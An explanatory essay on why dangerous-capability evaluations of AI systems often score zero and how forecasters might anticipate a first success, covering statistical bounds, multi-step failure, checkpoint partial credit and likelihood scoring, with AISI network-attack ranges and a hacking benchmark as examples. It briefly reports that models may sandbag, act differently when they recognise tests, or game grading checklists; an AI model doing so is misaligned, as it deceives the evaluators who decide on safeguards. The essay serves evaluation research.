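# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities that currently score zero

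## What a score of zero does and does not show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network, helping a novice make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research on its own. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model is released. Evaluators try to have the hardest tests ready before any system can pass them. Until one does, every system scores zero, so forecasters have no trend in the scores to extrapolate.

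One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and requires a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, covers ten attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model completed 16 steps on average but never all 32, so an evaluator who counts only complete takeovers would record 0 out of 10.

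### The bound after a run of failures

The quantity of interest is the pass rate, *p*: the probability that one attempt by a given model at a given task succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same throughout, *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high pass rate makes such a run of failures unlikely, so the run rules out high pass rates. By convention the cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

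*p*(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this expression for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

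After ten failures, the exact bound is 26% (the shortcut gives 30%). It falls to about 10% after 30 failures, about 1% after 300, and about 0.1% after 3,000. Lowering the bound tenfold takes roughly ten times as many attempts, which requires little compute for a short question but a great deal for a 100-million-token attack on a network. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of harmful model outputs and finds that it takes 299 trials to rule out a rate of 1% with a risk of error below 5%.

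The bound means that a pass rate above 26% would rarely produce ten failures in a row. It does not mean that Opus 4.6 probably had a pass rate near 26%, since a pass rate of zero would also produce ten failures. Lower pass rates remain possible, and some are high enough to matter. A model with a true pass rate of 5% fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time, yet a user who could make 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. By the same formula, 26% is also the detection limit, meaning the smallest pass rate that has a 95% chance of producing at least one success in ten attempts.

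How many repeated attempts a clean record covers also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models both failed ten attempts at each of four milestones in a task. It calculates how many more attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The record covers 169 attempts by an analytic bound, or 185 by a computer-assisted one, if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. These figures assume that an agent succeeds at least as often from the evaluators' prepared starting points as it would after reaching the same points by itself, which the test does not check.

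These calculations all require the number of attempts, so a bare "0%" cannot be turned into a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits the zeros and near-zeros that developers have published and finds that they count different things. OpenAI's figure covers repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google's counts challenges with 5 to 30 attempts each.

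The other weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent. If a misconfigured tool blocks every attempt, ten failures provide no more information than one. As Kaur notes, changing the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule also changes the measured pass rate, even if the model stays the same.

### Why long tasks stay at zero

Many dangerous tasks are long, and pass rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *q*. The whole task then succeeds with probability *q*^10. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

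| Success per step | Success on the ten-step task | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 25% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |

A developer's models could improve steadily on a ten-step task, with the success rate on each step rising by ten percentage points per generation, from 50% to 90%. The first three models would most likely score zero, the fourth would succeed about once in ten attempts, and the fifth three or four times. The early progress would not show up in the scores because, at 50% per step, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to be likely to see one success.

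Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this the "multiplicative barrier". In their example, a problem has five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, and 128 samples will usually contain no solution. At 70% per step, it solves the problem 17% of the time, and 128 samples will almost certainly contain several solutions.

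Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same relation for length and show that success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*q*) steps. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. When step accuracy is already high, a gain that looks negligible on a short test therefore multiplies the length of task a model can complete half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to working time instead of steps. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted the results of one large set of software and research tasks fairly well. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

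Real agents sometimes do worse than this arithmetic predicts and sometimes better. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Most got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in that experiment fell below 50% within 15 turns, because accuracy per step dropped as the task went on. This happened partly because the models' earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely, though models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for one model, Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of short tasks. That predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long, but the model solved 22%. The average over all ten models in that study fell less than predicted, from 76% on short tasks to about 50% on long ones, where the same calculation would give about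 34%.

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". It also points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same declining curve, so success rates sorted by task length can't show which explanation is right. If failure rates do decline within tasks, a forecast that compounds the failure rate from short tasks will predict that long tasks come within reach later than they actually do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right. The table helps explain why scores stay at zero and then rise abruptly, but it is a poor guide to when they will rise.

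### Causes of a floor score

A model with a small but real chance of success can therefore score zero because it had too few attempts or because the task has too many steps. Running more attempts addresses the first problem. For a long chain of steps, it is usually more informative to look at the individual steps, as AISI did when it reported the 16 out of 32.

Sometimes the model scores zero because it lacks knowledge or skill that the task requires, and no realistic number of attempts would produce a success. Two such models can still differ greatly in how close they are to succeeding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable.

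On some tests, a model with no relevant ability still scores above zero. Random guessing on questions with four options scores 25% on average, so a score of 25% on a biology quiz is no evidence of knowledge. With other scoring rules, this floor is harder to spot. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark on which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A rule that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 out of 1. Five of the 21 models scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A low score on such a test is ambiguous until someone works out what a model could score without reading the questions.

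Weak elicitation is a common cause of zero scores. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, token budget and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A larger budget alone can matter nearly as much. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%. Neither model began at zero, but gains of this size could easily raise a score above zero on a harder task. The zero-success bound limits the pass rate only with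 the tools that were tested, so even ten thousand failures with poor tools leave the pass rate with better ones unknown.

A model may also score zero because its safety training leads it to refuse the task, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as tests and to behave differently in them than in ordinary use. Refusals are easier to address, since developers can test versions of a model with the refusals largely trained out. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using such versions and checking for both refusal and sandbagging before treating a low score as a lack of ability.

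A single score of zero can have several causes. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", was built around industrial control systems. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that AISI tested alongside Opus 4.6, failed to complete it. AISI warned against reading this as weakness in attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* supported the warning in May 2026, when it reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

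### Why safety decisions depend on the zeros

Governments and companies rely partly on these evaluations when they decide whether to release a model. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, and test results determine whether those safeguards apply. Test results can also inform estimates of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing thresholds for cyber risk on expected annual harm, which is the number of attacks in a year times the probability that an attack succeeds times the harm from each success. It uses results from a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network as a proxy for what models can do. If someone entered a probability of zero because a model had failed every attempt, the expected harm would be zero, however many attacks there were.

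A safety framework also has to cover the time between tests. Developers usually look for precursors, which are measurable changes that come before the dangerous capability. If a model shows no precursor, the developer assumes it is safe to keep scaling up for a while before testing again. Barnett and Thiergart call the presumed gap in difficulty between the precursor and the dangerous capability a "safety buffer", and they argue that nothing guarantees it.

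Because success rates compound across steps, the buffer could fail without any break in the underlying trend. Suppose models again get ten attempts each at the ten-step task. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time would score zero three times out of four, and an evaluator who saw that zero might reasonably judge the capability to be distant. If the next model reached 90% per step, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, and on average more than three times. The developer would have gone from no visible sign of the capability to a working one in a single generation. Recording the results of each step would have revealed the 70% rate, though it is a separate question whether such rates can be used to forecast when a capability will arrive.

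### Onset, lead time and false alarm

Comparing forecasting methods requires defining when a capability arrives and what counts as a warning. The onset of a capability is the first model, date or amount of training at which success on the task rises measurably above the floor. It depends partly on the evaluator's budget, because more attempts per model reveal the same capability earlier in a series of models. With ten attempts per model, an evaluator can reliably detect a capability only once its pass rate reaches about 26%; with 300 attempts, about 1% is enough.

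Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range in The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, after Opus 4.6 had succeeded in none of its 10. These results do not establish that the capability first appeared between the two models. If both had the same pass rate and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten by chance. The average number of steps completed, 22 against 16, is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was better.

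Lead time is the interval between a method's alarm and the capability's onset, measured in months, training steps or multiples of training compute. An alarm six months ahead leaves time to prepare safeguards, but one a week ahead may leave almost none. A method can achieve long lead times by sounding the alarm constantly, so they mean little without a count of false alarms, which are alarms for a capability that does not then arrive. Counting them requires cases in which the capability never appears, and most research on early warning has lacked such cases. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) deliberately created them with 18 training runs that lacked either the necessary data or a necessary part of the network. Its forecasting system raised no alarms in these runs, but by the formula above, zero alarms in 18 runs still allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

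Researchers disagree about how to get early warning of a capability that still scores zero. Some think that failed attempts already contain a trend, which evaluators can detect with finer scores, such as partial credit for completed steps or the probability that a model assigns to a correct answer. Others would keep the pass-or-fail score, make many more attempts, and treat any remaining zeros as upper bounds on the success rate in a statistical model. Others use a difficulty ladder, a set of related tasks ordered from ones that models already solve to ones that none can, and predict from progress on the easier tasks when models will solve the harder ones. Sceptics argue that some capabilities will arrive with no warning in the scores, however finely or often anyone measures them, and that safety plans should allow for this.

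## The view that finer scoring reveals hidden progress

When an agent spends hours trying to break into a network and fails, some of its commands may have worked, but under pass-or-fail scoring the attempt still scores zero. Researchers who favour finer scoring think that abilities grow smoothly as developers train larger models for longer, and that pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse to show this growth. If they are right, evaluators already have the data they need in the records of failed attempts. Scoring those attempts more finely would produce scores that rise as models improve, and a forecaster could extend the trend to the point where models begin to succeed.

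For such a forecast to work, the finer score must rise steadily while the pass rate is still zero, and the forecaster must know which finer score corresponds to success. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence for the first condition. The second is harder to meet because nobody can observe the score that corresponds to success on a task no model has completed.

### Jumps that depend on the metric

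Some researchers reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire all at once. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Their paper is the best-known statement of this view.

Suppose, for example, that the answer to an addition problem has five digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability *q*. The model writes the whole answer correctly with probability *q*^5, and the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − *q*). As *q* rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. The share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 59%, with nearly half of that gain in the last step. An evaluator who marks only perfect answers would therefore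 see a jump where counting wrong digits would show steady progress.

The three researchers re-plotted earlier results using metrics that gave credit for nearly correct answers. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models produced steadily more accurate strings of digits on addition problems. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper was more cautious than this, and according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), it found mostly smooth curves across model families but did not rule out some genuine jumps.

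Schaeffer and his co-authors studied only abilities that had already appeared in some larger model, so they could look back from a known success and find the smooth curve that led up to it. They did not have to predict where on the curve success would begin.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, disputed the general claim. They took models saved at different points in training and re-scored them on two multiple-choice exams with two continuous metrics. One was the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The other, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Like accuracy, both began to improve only once the model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting ordinary text) had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*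 (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting points fell into separate clusters even under a continuous metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues from this exchange that the mathematical form of a metric settles little until someone works out how it relates to mastery of the task.

Counting correct digits seems to reveal progress because a model can get more digits of a five-digit answer right before it gets the whole answer right, which can't happen with a multiple-choice question. If so, finer scoring should help most with long tasks, which include many of the dangerous ones.

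### Partial credit from checkpoints

The most direct way to score an incomplete attempt is to give credit for the parts that the agent completed. The evaluator splits the task into checkpoints, decides what evidence would show that the agent reached each one, and checks the log of the attempt for that evidence. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for hacking with a benchmark called DeepRed.

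DeepRed consists of ten "capture the flag" challenges. In each, the agent controls one virtual machine and attacks another over a private network. It must gain full administrator (root) access and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. DeepRed's checkpoints come from the write-ups that people often publish after solving such challenges. Each checkpoint is a result that can be confirmed from the log, such as recovering a password or opening a command shell on the target, whatever tool the agent used. In the HelpDesk challenge, for instance, the agent has to exploit a web flaw that exposes files, use stolen credentials, and then abuse a software installer to gain root. An agent that recovers the credentials and then stalls earns credit only for the early checkpoints.

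Grading a log by hand took several hours at first and just under an hour with practice, so the team automated it. One language model summarizes the log, and a second, the judge, compares the summary with the checkpoints. To check the automated grades, the team had four people grade 60 logs, two to a log. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people averaged 0.78. The best combination of models reached 0.72 with the human graders. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, however, agreement fell below chance with all four judge models, probably because the summaries left out or garbled the evidence. A forecaster who switched graders halfway through a series of models could easily mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

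The team then ran ten models three times on every challenge, with at most 60 steps per run.

| Model | Average share of checkpoints completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 35% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 22% |
| Devstral 2512 | 21% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 20% |
| Palmyra X5 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% |
| Nova-2 Lite v1 | 13% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 5% |

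In preliminary tests, no agent captured the root flag in any of the ten challenges. A pass-or-fail score would have given those agents all zero, but the models' checkpoint scores differ by up to a factor of seven. This is good evidence that finer scoring can distinguish between models that would otherwise all score zero. The team set a price limit when it chose the models, so the table provides little information about the strongest systems of the time.

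The table is weaker evidence that the scores can predict the first success. It is a snapshot of ten models from different developers, so it does not show how quickly the scores rise, or how high they are when a model first captures a flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, largely by surveying the target, and then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed. Others obtained an ordinary user account and searched for the flag without trying to gain root. Better surveying alone could therefore raise a model's score considerably without bringing it closer to the last checkpoints. A later section uses the AISI network ranges to partly answer whether progress on the early parts of an attack extends to the final ones.

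Checkpoints also measure progress along a particular route. Each DeepRed challenge has a single known solution, so its checkpoints are easy to list. For a task with several solutions, the team recommends a separate sequence of checkpoints for each. These sequences still cover only the routes someone has thought of, and an agent that found a new one might earn little credit until it succeeded.

### Attempts that meet every requirement and still fail

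Writing checkpoints for each task takes expert time. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, have a language model do most of this work but restrict what it can write. They give the model each task's instructions and the code for its official pass-or-fail check, but no attempts or reference solution. The model writes a list of requirements meant to apply to any valid way of completing the task, and each item must quote the instructions word for word. For the 87 tasks in their main collection, this produced 713 items, a median of eight per task.

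A second model then grades each item from the log as "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may count only displayed outputs and file contents as evidence, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to have done something. The score is the share of "yes" among items graded "yes" or "no". In a small check of the method, four runs in which the agent did no substantive work all scored zero, the same floor as under the old score.

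One of the tasks, an analysis of sales data, shows both the use of the method and its main weakness. Three runs all failed the official check, although according to the log they had met three, five and nine of the nine requirements. The third run scores 9/9, or 1.0, on the log alone, but it failed because the official check rejected the file it had saved. Qin and colleagues also report a version that adds the official result as a tenth item, which lowers that run's score to 0.9. A forecaster who saw only the partial credit would expect success to be imminent or already here under either version, but neither score measures how often the model would pass.

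Other runs showed the same problem. Across 4,455 runs, the presence or absence of a failed checklist item in the log matched the official result only 66% of the time. The checklist score ranked a random passing run above a random failing one about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. When the same judge model gave each run a single overall score, the figure was 62%. Human annotators who saw only the logs also struggled, rating the progress of passing runs at 8.86 out of 10 on average and that of failing runs at 7.88.

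How well finer scoring works depends largely on whether the log contains evidence of progress. When the researchers paired a passing run with a failing run of the same task in a set of command-line tasks, the passing run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs and lower in only two. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, 58 of 74 such pairs were tied. For one of these bugs, both runs met all three requirements implied by the bug report, and only the official tests could distinguish the working repair from the faulty one. The same difficulty could arise with a laboratory protocol or attack code, which might meet every written requirement and still not work.

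The checklists detect real differences between failures. Qin and colleagues compared matched runs with and without a set of written instructions for the agent, and in 879 pairs both runs failed. With the instructions, the score rose by more than 0.10 in 21% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 19%. Re-scoring the same runs typically moved scores by only about 0.04, so grading noise is unlikely to explain most of these changes. But because scores rose about as often as they fell, a forecaster would need to average many runs per model before inferring a trend.

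Another risk is that developers will train models on the checklists. Qin and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for each item could learn to produce log entries that satisfy the wording without doing the work. Partial credit would then rise with no change in the pass rate.

### The likelihood of a correct answer

Likelihood scoring does not require the model to attempt the task at all. The evaluator gives the model the task followed by a correct answer. At each position, the evaluator records the probability that the model assigned to the next token of that answer, given everything before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-likelihood of the answer:

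*S* = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ

Every term is zero or negative, and the total approaches zero as the probability the model assigns to the answer approaches one. The evaluator computes *S* for each new model and plots the results.

Suppose the correct answer is 20 tokens long. The oldest model in a series assigns each token a probability of 20% (in practice this would vary by token), and each new model multiplies that probability by 1.5. The last column gives the chance that the model would write exactly this answer if it sampled from its own probabilities.

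| Model | Probability per token | *S* | Chance of writing this exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | −32.2 | 1 in 95 trillion |
| Second | 30% | −24.1 | 1 in 29 billion |
| Third | 45% | −16.0 | 1 in 9 million |
| Fourth | 67.5% | −7.9 | 1 in 2,600 |

If this were the only acceptable answer, all four models would most likely score zero in 300 attempts each. But the answer's log-likelihood rises by about 8 from each model to the next. Computing it once per model reveals a difference between the first and second models that no practical number of attempts could detect.

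The example also shows where extrapolation becomes difficult. A total of zero means the model is certain to write the answer, so the fifth model cannot gain another 8, and the straight line has to bend. The exact shape of the bend matters a great deal for safety decisions, because a difference that is small on the table's scale can greatly change how often the model writes the answer. At a total of −3 it would do so 5% of the time, and at −1 it would do so 37% of the time.

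Most tasks have more than one correct answer, and a model may be more likely to give a different one from the evaluator's. The last column then gives a lower bound on the pass rate, provided the model generates its answers in the same way as in the calculation. A run of failures gives an upper bound. For the third model, 300 failures would put the pass rate below about 1%, and the likelihood of the reference solution would put it above 1 in 9 million, which is a very wide range. With a reference solution of several hundred tokens, the lower bound would be too small to be useful.

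Likelihoods can still predict pass rates if the two move together from one model to the next. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this with Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used saved copies from throughout training and scored them on 128 school maths problems and 128 harder competition problems. For each copy they calculated *G*, the average probability of the reference solutions, and pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a problem, averaged over the problems. Then they fitted a curve:

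−ln(pass@*k*) = ξ + *K* · (−ln *G*)^κ

The constants ξ, *K* and κ depend on the number of attempts. To test the likelihood curve as a forecast, the researchers fitted it to models that used less compute and predicted the pass rate of the model that used the most. On the school problems, the constants settled at their final values even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The constants of a curve based on compute alone settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The likelihood curve lost this advantage on the competition problems, because its exponent κ was stable over a factor of only about 100. Even on the school problems, the stable constants did not clearly improve the forecasts. The likelihood curve's prediction errors were slightly smaller than the compute curve's for few attempts and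 slightly larger for many.

The left-hand side of the formula has no finite value when a model never succeeds, so a model that scores zero cannot help fit the curve. The researchers handled very low pass rates by sampling heavily, with *k* as high as 10,000. Their method can therefore extend a trend downwards from models that rarely succeed, but it needs some successes.

It is also unclear why the method works. The number of valid solutions to a maths problem probably grows exponentially with their length, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues say it is not obvious why the probability of one particular solution should track the pass rate so closely. They leave open whether the relationship would hold if developers optimised for it.

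### Choosing the reference text

The choice of reference text matters more than the choice of formula. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict the reasoning scores of large models from a small 1-billion-parameter model. The small model's accuracy was little help because, on 500 competition maths problems, it was noisy and drifted downwards during training while the larger models improved.

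Their method, rBridge, replaces the benchmark's reference answer with the step-by-step reasoning of a much stronger model. The small model reads this reasoning, and each token contributes a cost:

cost = −ln *p*(small) × *w*

Here *p*(small) is the small model's probability for the token. The weight *w* is the stronger model's probability for the same token, averaged over the token's letters because the two models have different vocabularies, and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weighting assumes that a strong model gives the highest probability to tokens that the problem determines, and lower probability to tokens that are a matter of formatting or style, which should count for less.

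To test it, the researchers compared the small model with models of 13 billion and 32 billion parameters at 15 points in training, using six benchmarks in maths, science, coding and common sense. The table shows how much of the variation in the large model's scores each measure of the small model explained on average. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure of the small model | 13-billion model | 32-billion model |
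|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood of the benchmark's reference answer | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood of a stronger model's reasoning | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same with weights (rBridge) | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The probability of the correct answer, a continuous metric, did worse than plain accuracy, so being continuous is not enough to make a metric better. Nearly all of the improvement came from using a stronger model's reasoning as the reference text, and the weights added very little. Koh and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, because worked reasoning in full sentences resembles the text small models train on. A benchmark's reference answers are often terse or oddly formatted, so a small model's probabilities for them are mostly noise.

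These comparisons all used one series of models trained on one dataset. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) made a harder comparison, of 18 finished reasoning models from six families. rBridge ranked these models poorly. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.33 with their true ranking on six difficult benchmarks, no better than the 0.36 from loss on ordinary web text.

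Finished models have been through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. This can change a model's probabilities in ways that have little to do with ability. It may explain the poor result, but the 18 models also differed in design and training data. In the earlier study, fine-tuning the large model did no harm as long as the small one remained a raw text predictor, and rBridge still accounted for 85% of the variation.

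Patel and colleagues got much better results by recording more statistics from each pass through the candidate model. They had three strong open models write solutions, then ran the last 1,000 tokens of each solution through the candidate. At every token they recorded ten statistics, including the rank of the solution's token among the candidate's predictions, whether it was in the top five, and how widely the candidate spread its probability. Eight ways of weighting the tokens turned these statistics into 80 scores. They learned a combination of the scores on four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, where the average rank correlation was 0.81. A single score chosen in the same way reached only 0.54, and no one score was best on every benchmark.

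They also fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model and used them to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute, but the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On the difficult reasoning benchmarks, the researchers extrapolated the finer scores with small errors but did not forecast accuracy. They have not tested the method on agents.

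### From answers to sequences of actions

Most dangerous-capability tests involve agents, which act, observe the result and act again. Likelihood scoring extends to them if the reference text is a recorded sequence of actions. The evaluator shows the model the task and everything that had happened up to a given point in the recording, and reads off the probability it assigns to the action that came next. For a sequence of *T* actions the total is

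*A* = Σ ln π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), summed over *t* = 0, …, *T* − 1

where *a*ₜ is the recorded action at step *t*, *h*ₜ is the history before it, and π is the model's probability for that action.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model assigned log-probabilities to the 10,388 actions in 500 recorded attempts at tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Two of the 100 models had produced the recordings. The researchers subtracted each model's average from its log-probabilities, which left a profile of the actions it gave more or less probability than usual. They then hid one model's success rate at a time and predicted it from the success rates of the models with the most similar profiles.

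On 50 new ALFWorld tasks, success rates predicted from the profiles correlated with actual rates at *r* = 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. The profile predictions were typically off by 9 percentage points. The profiles also predicted success better than model size did on software function-calling tasks, and slightly better in another text game, but model size was the better predictor on a set of web-page tasks.

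The simplest likelihood score, each model's average log-likelihood over all the actions, had a correlation of only 0.20 with ALFWorld success in the same test. An overall average may still be informative within one family of models, as it was for Pythia and in the rBridge experiments. Across families, Fujikawa and colleagues found that the useful information was in which actions a model favoured in which situations.

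The method cannot predict a first success, because it bases its forecasts on the success rates of the most similar other models. If every model in the comparison scored zero, the forecast would also be zero. This did not happen in any of the four environments, because each contained tasks that some models could complete.

Likelihood scoring is also limited by access. It requires the model's probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, and many commercial models, including most of the strongest, are available only through interfaces that do not return them. Fujikawa and colleagues had to leave such models out. Developers can run the calculation themselves, but outside evaluators would need their cooperation. Probabilities are needed only from the model under test. The expert can be a person or a closed model, since Patel and colleagues use only the expert's text. For some dangerous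 tasks, that text would itself be hazardous, because a full reference solution would be a set of instructions for causing harm. Partial credit can be scored from the log alone, without the model's probabilities.

### Whether any test began at the floor

None of these researchers tested whether finer scores could forecast the first success on a task that every model had failed. But several did find useful information in individual models whose accuracy was at the floor, such as the 1-billion-parameter model in the rBridge experiments. Patel and colleagues studied even smaller models, with 4 million to 90 million parameters, which other researchers had trained on 25 different datasets. Models this small score close to chance on many benchmarks, but the best of the finer scores correctly predicted more than 85% of the time which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model,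 using about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute.

In both cases, larger models could already do the tasks. Koh and colleagues used the larger models' accuracy to match values of the finer score to levels of success. Patel and colleagues needed the larger models only to check their ranking of datasets, but such a ranking does not predict when a model will first succeed.

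For an unsolved task, a forecaster would have to estimate the relationship between score and success from other data. In a less demanding test of this approach, Koh and colleagues fitted the relationship on models trained with one dataset and applied it, unchanged, to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with another. The predictions were within 1.5 percentage points on four benchmarks and off by 9.7 points on the fifth, a test of common sense. The benchmarks were the same throughout, and the larger models already scored above zero on all of them. Applying the relationship to a different, harder task is a bigger step, and a ten-point error would exceed the pass rate of a model that had only just begun to succeed.

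## The view that a zero is a bound to be sampled and modelled

A finer score has to be converted back into a pass rate, and nobody can check the conversion on a task that every model fails. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping the pass-or-fail score and treating a zero as a count from a finite number of attempts. On this view, evaluators should make more attempts to detect smaller pass rates, then fit a statistical model that treats the remaining zeros as evidence of a low pass rate, which may still be above zero.

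This approach is attractive because it forecasts the outcome people care about, such as whether an attack works. But measuring small pass rates takes many attempts, and the statistical models need some successes.

### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this approach, called PassUntil. The model generates answers, and the evaluator checks each one as it comes, until *r* have passed. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated pass rate is *r*/*K*. With *r* = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 4,000th attempt has an estimated pass rate of 0.025%. The researchers set *r* to 1 or 2 and gave up after 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, depending on the test.

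The estimate *r*/*K* is the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable, but it is rough when *r* is this small. If the first success comes early by luck, the estimate is far too high. When the true pass rate is 0.1% and *r* is 1, the estimates average about 0.7%.

At a pass rate of *p*, reaching *r* successes takes *r*/*p* attempts on average. One success therefore takes about 1,000 attempts at a pass rate of 0.1% and about 100,000 at 0.001%. With AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network, those attempts could use 100 billion and 10 trillion tokens respectively.

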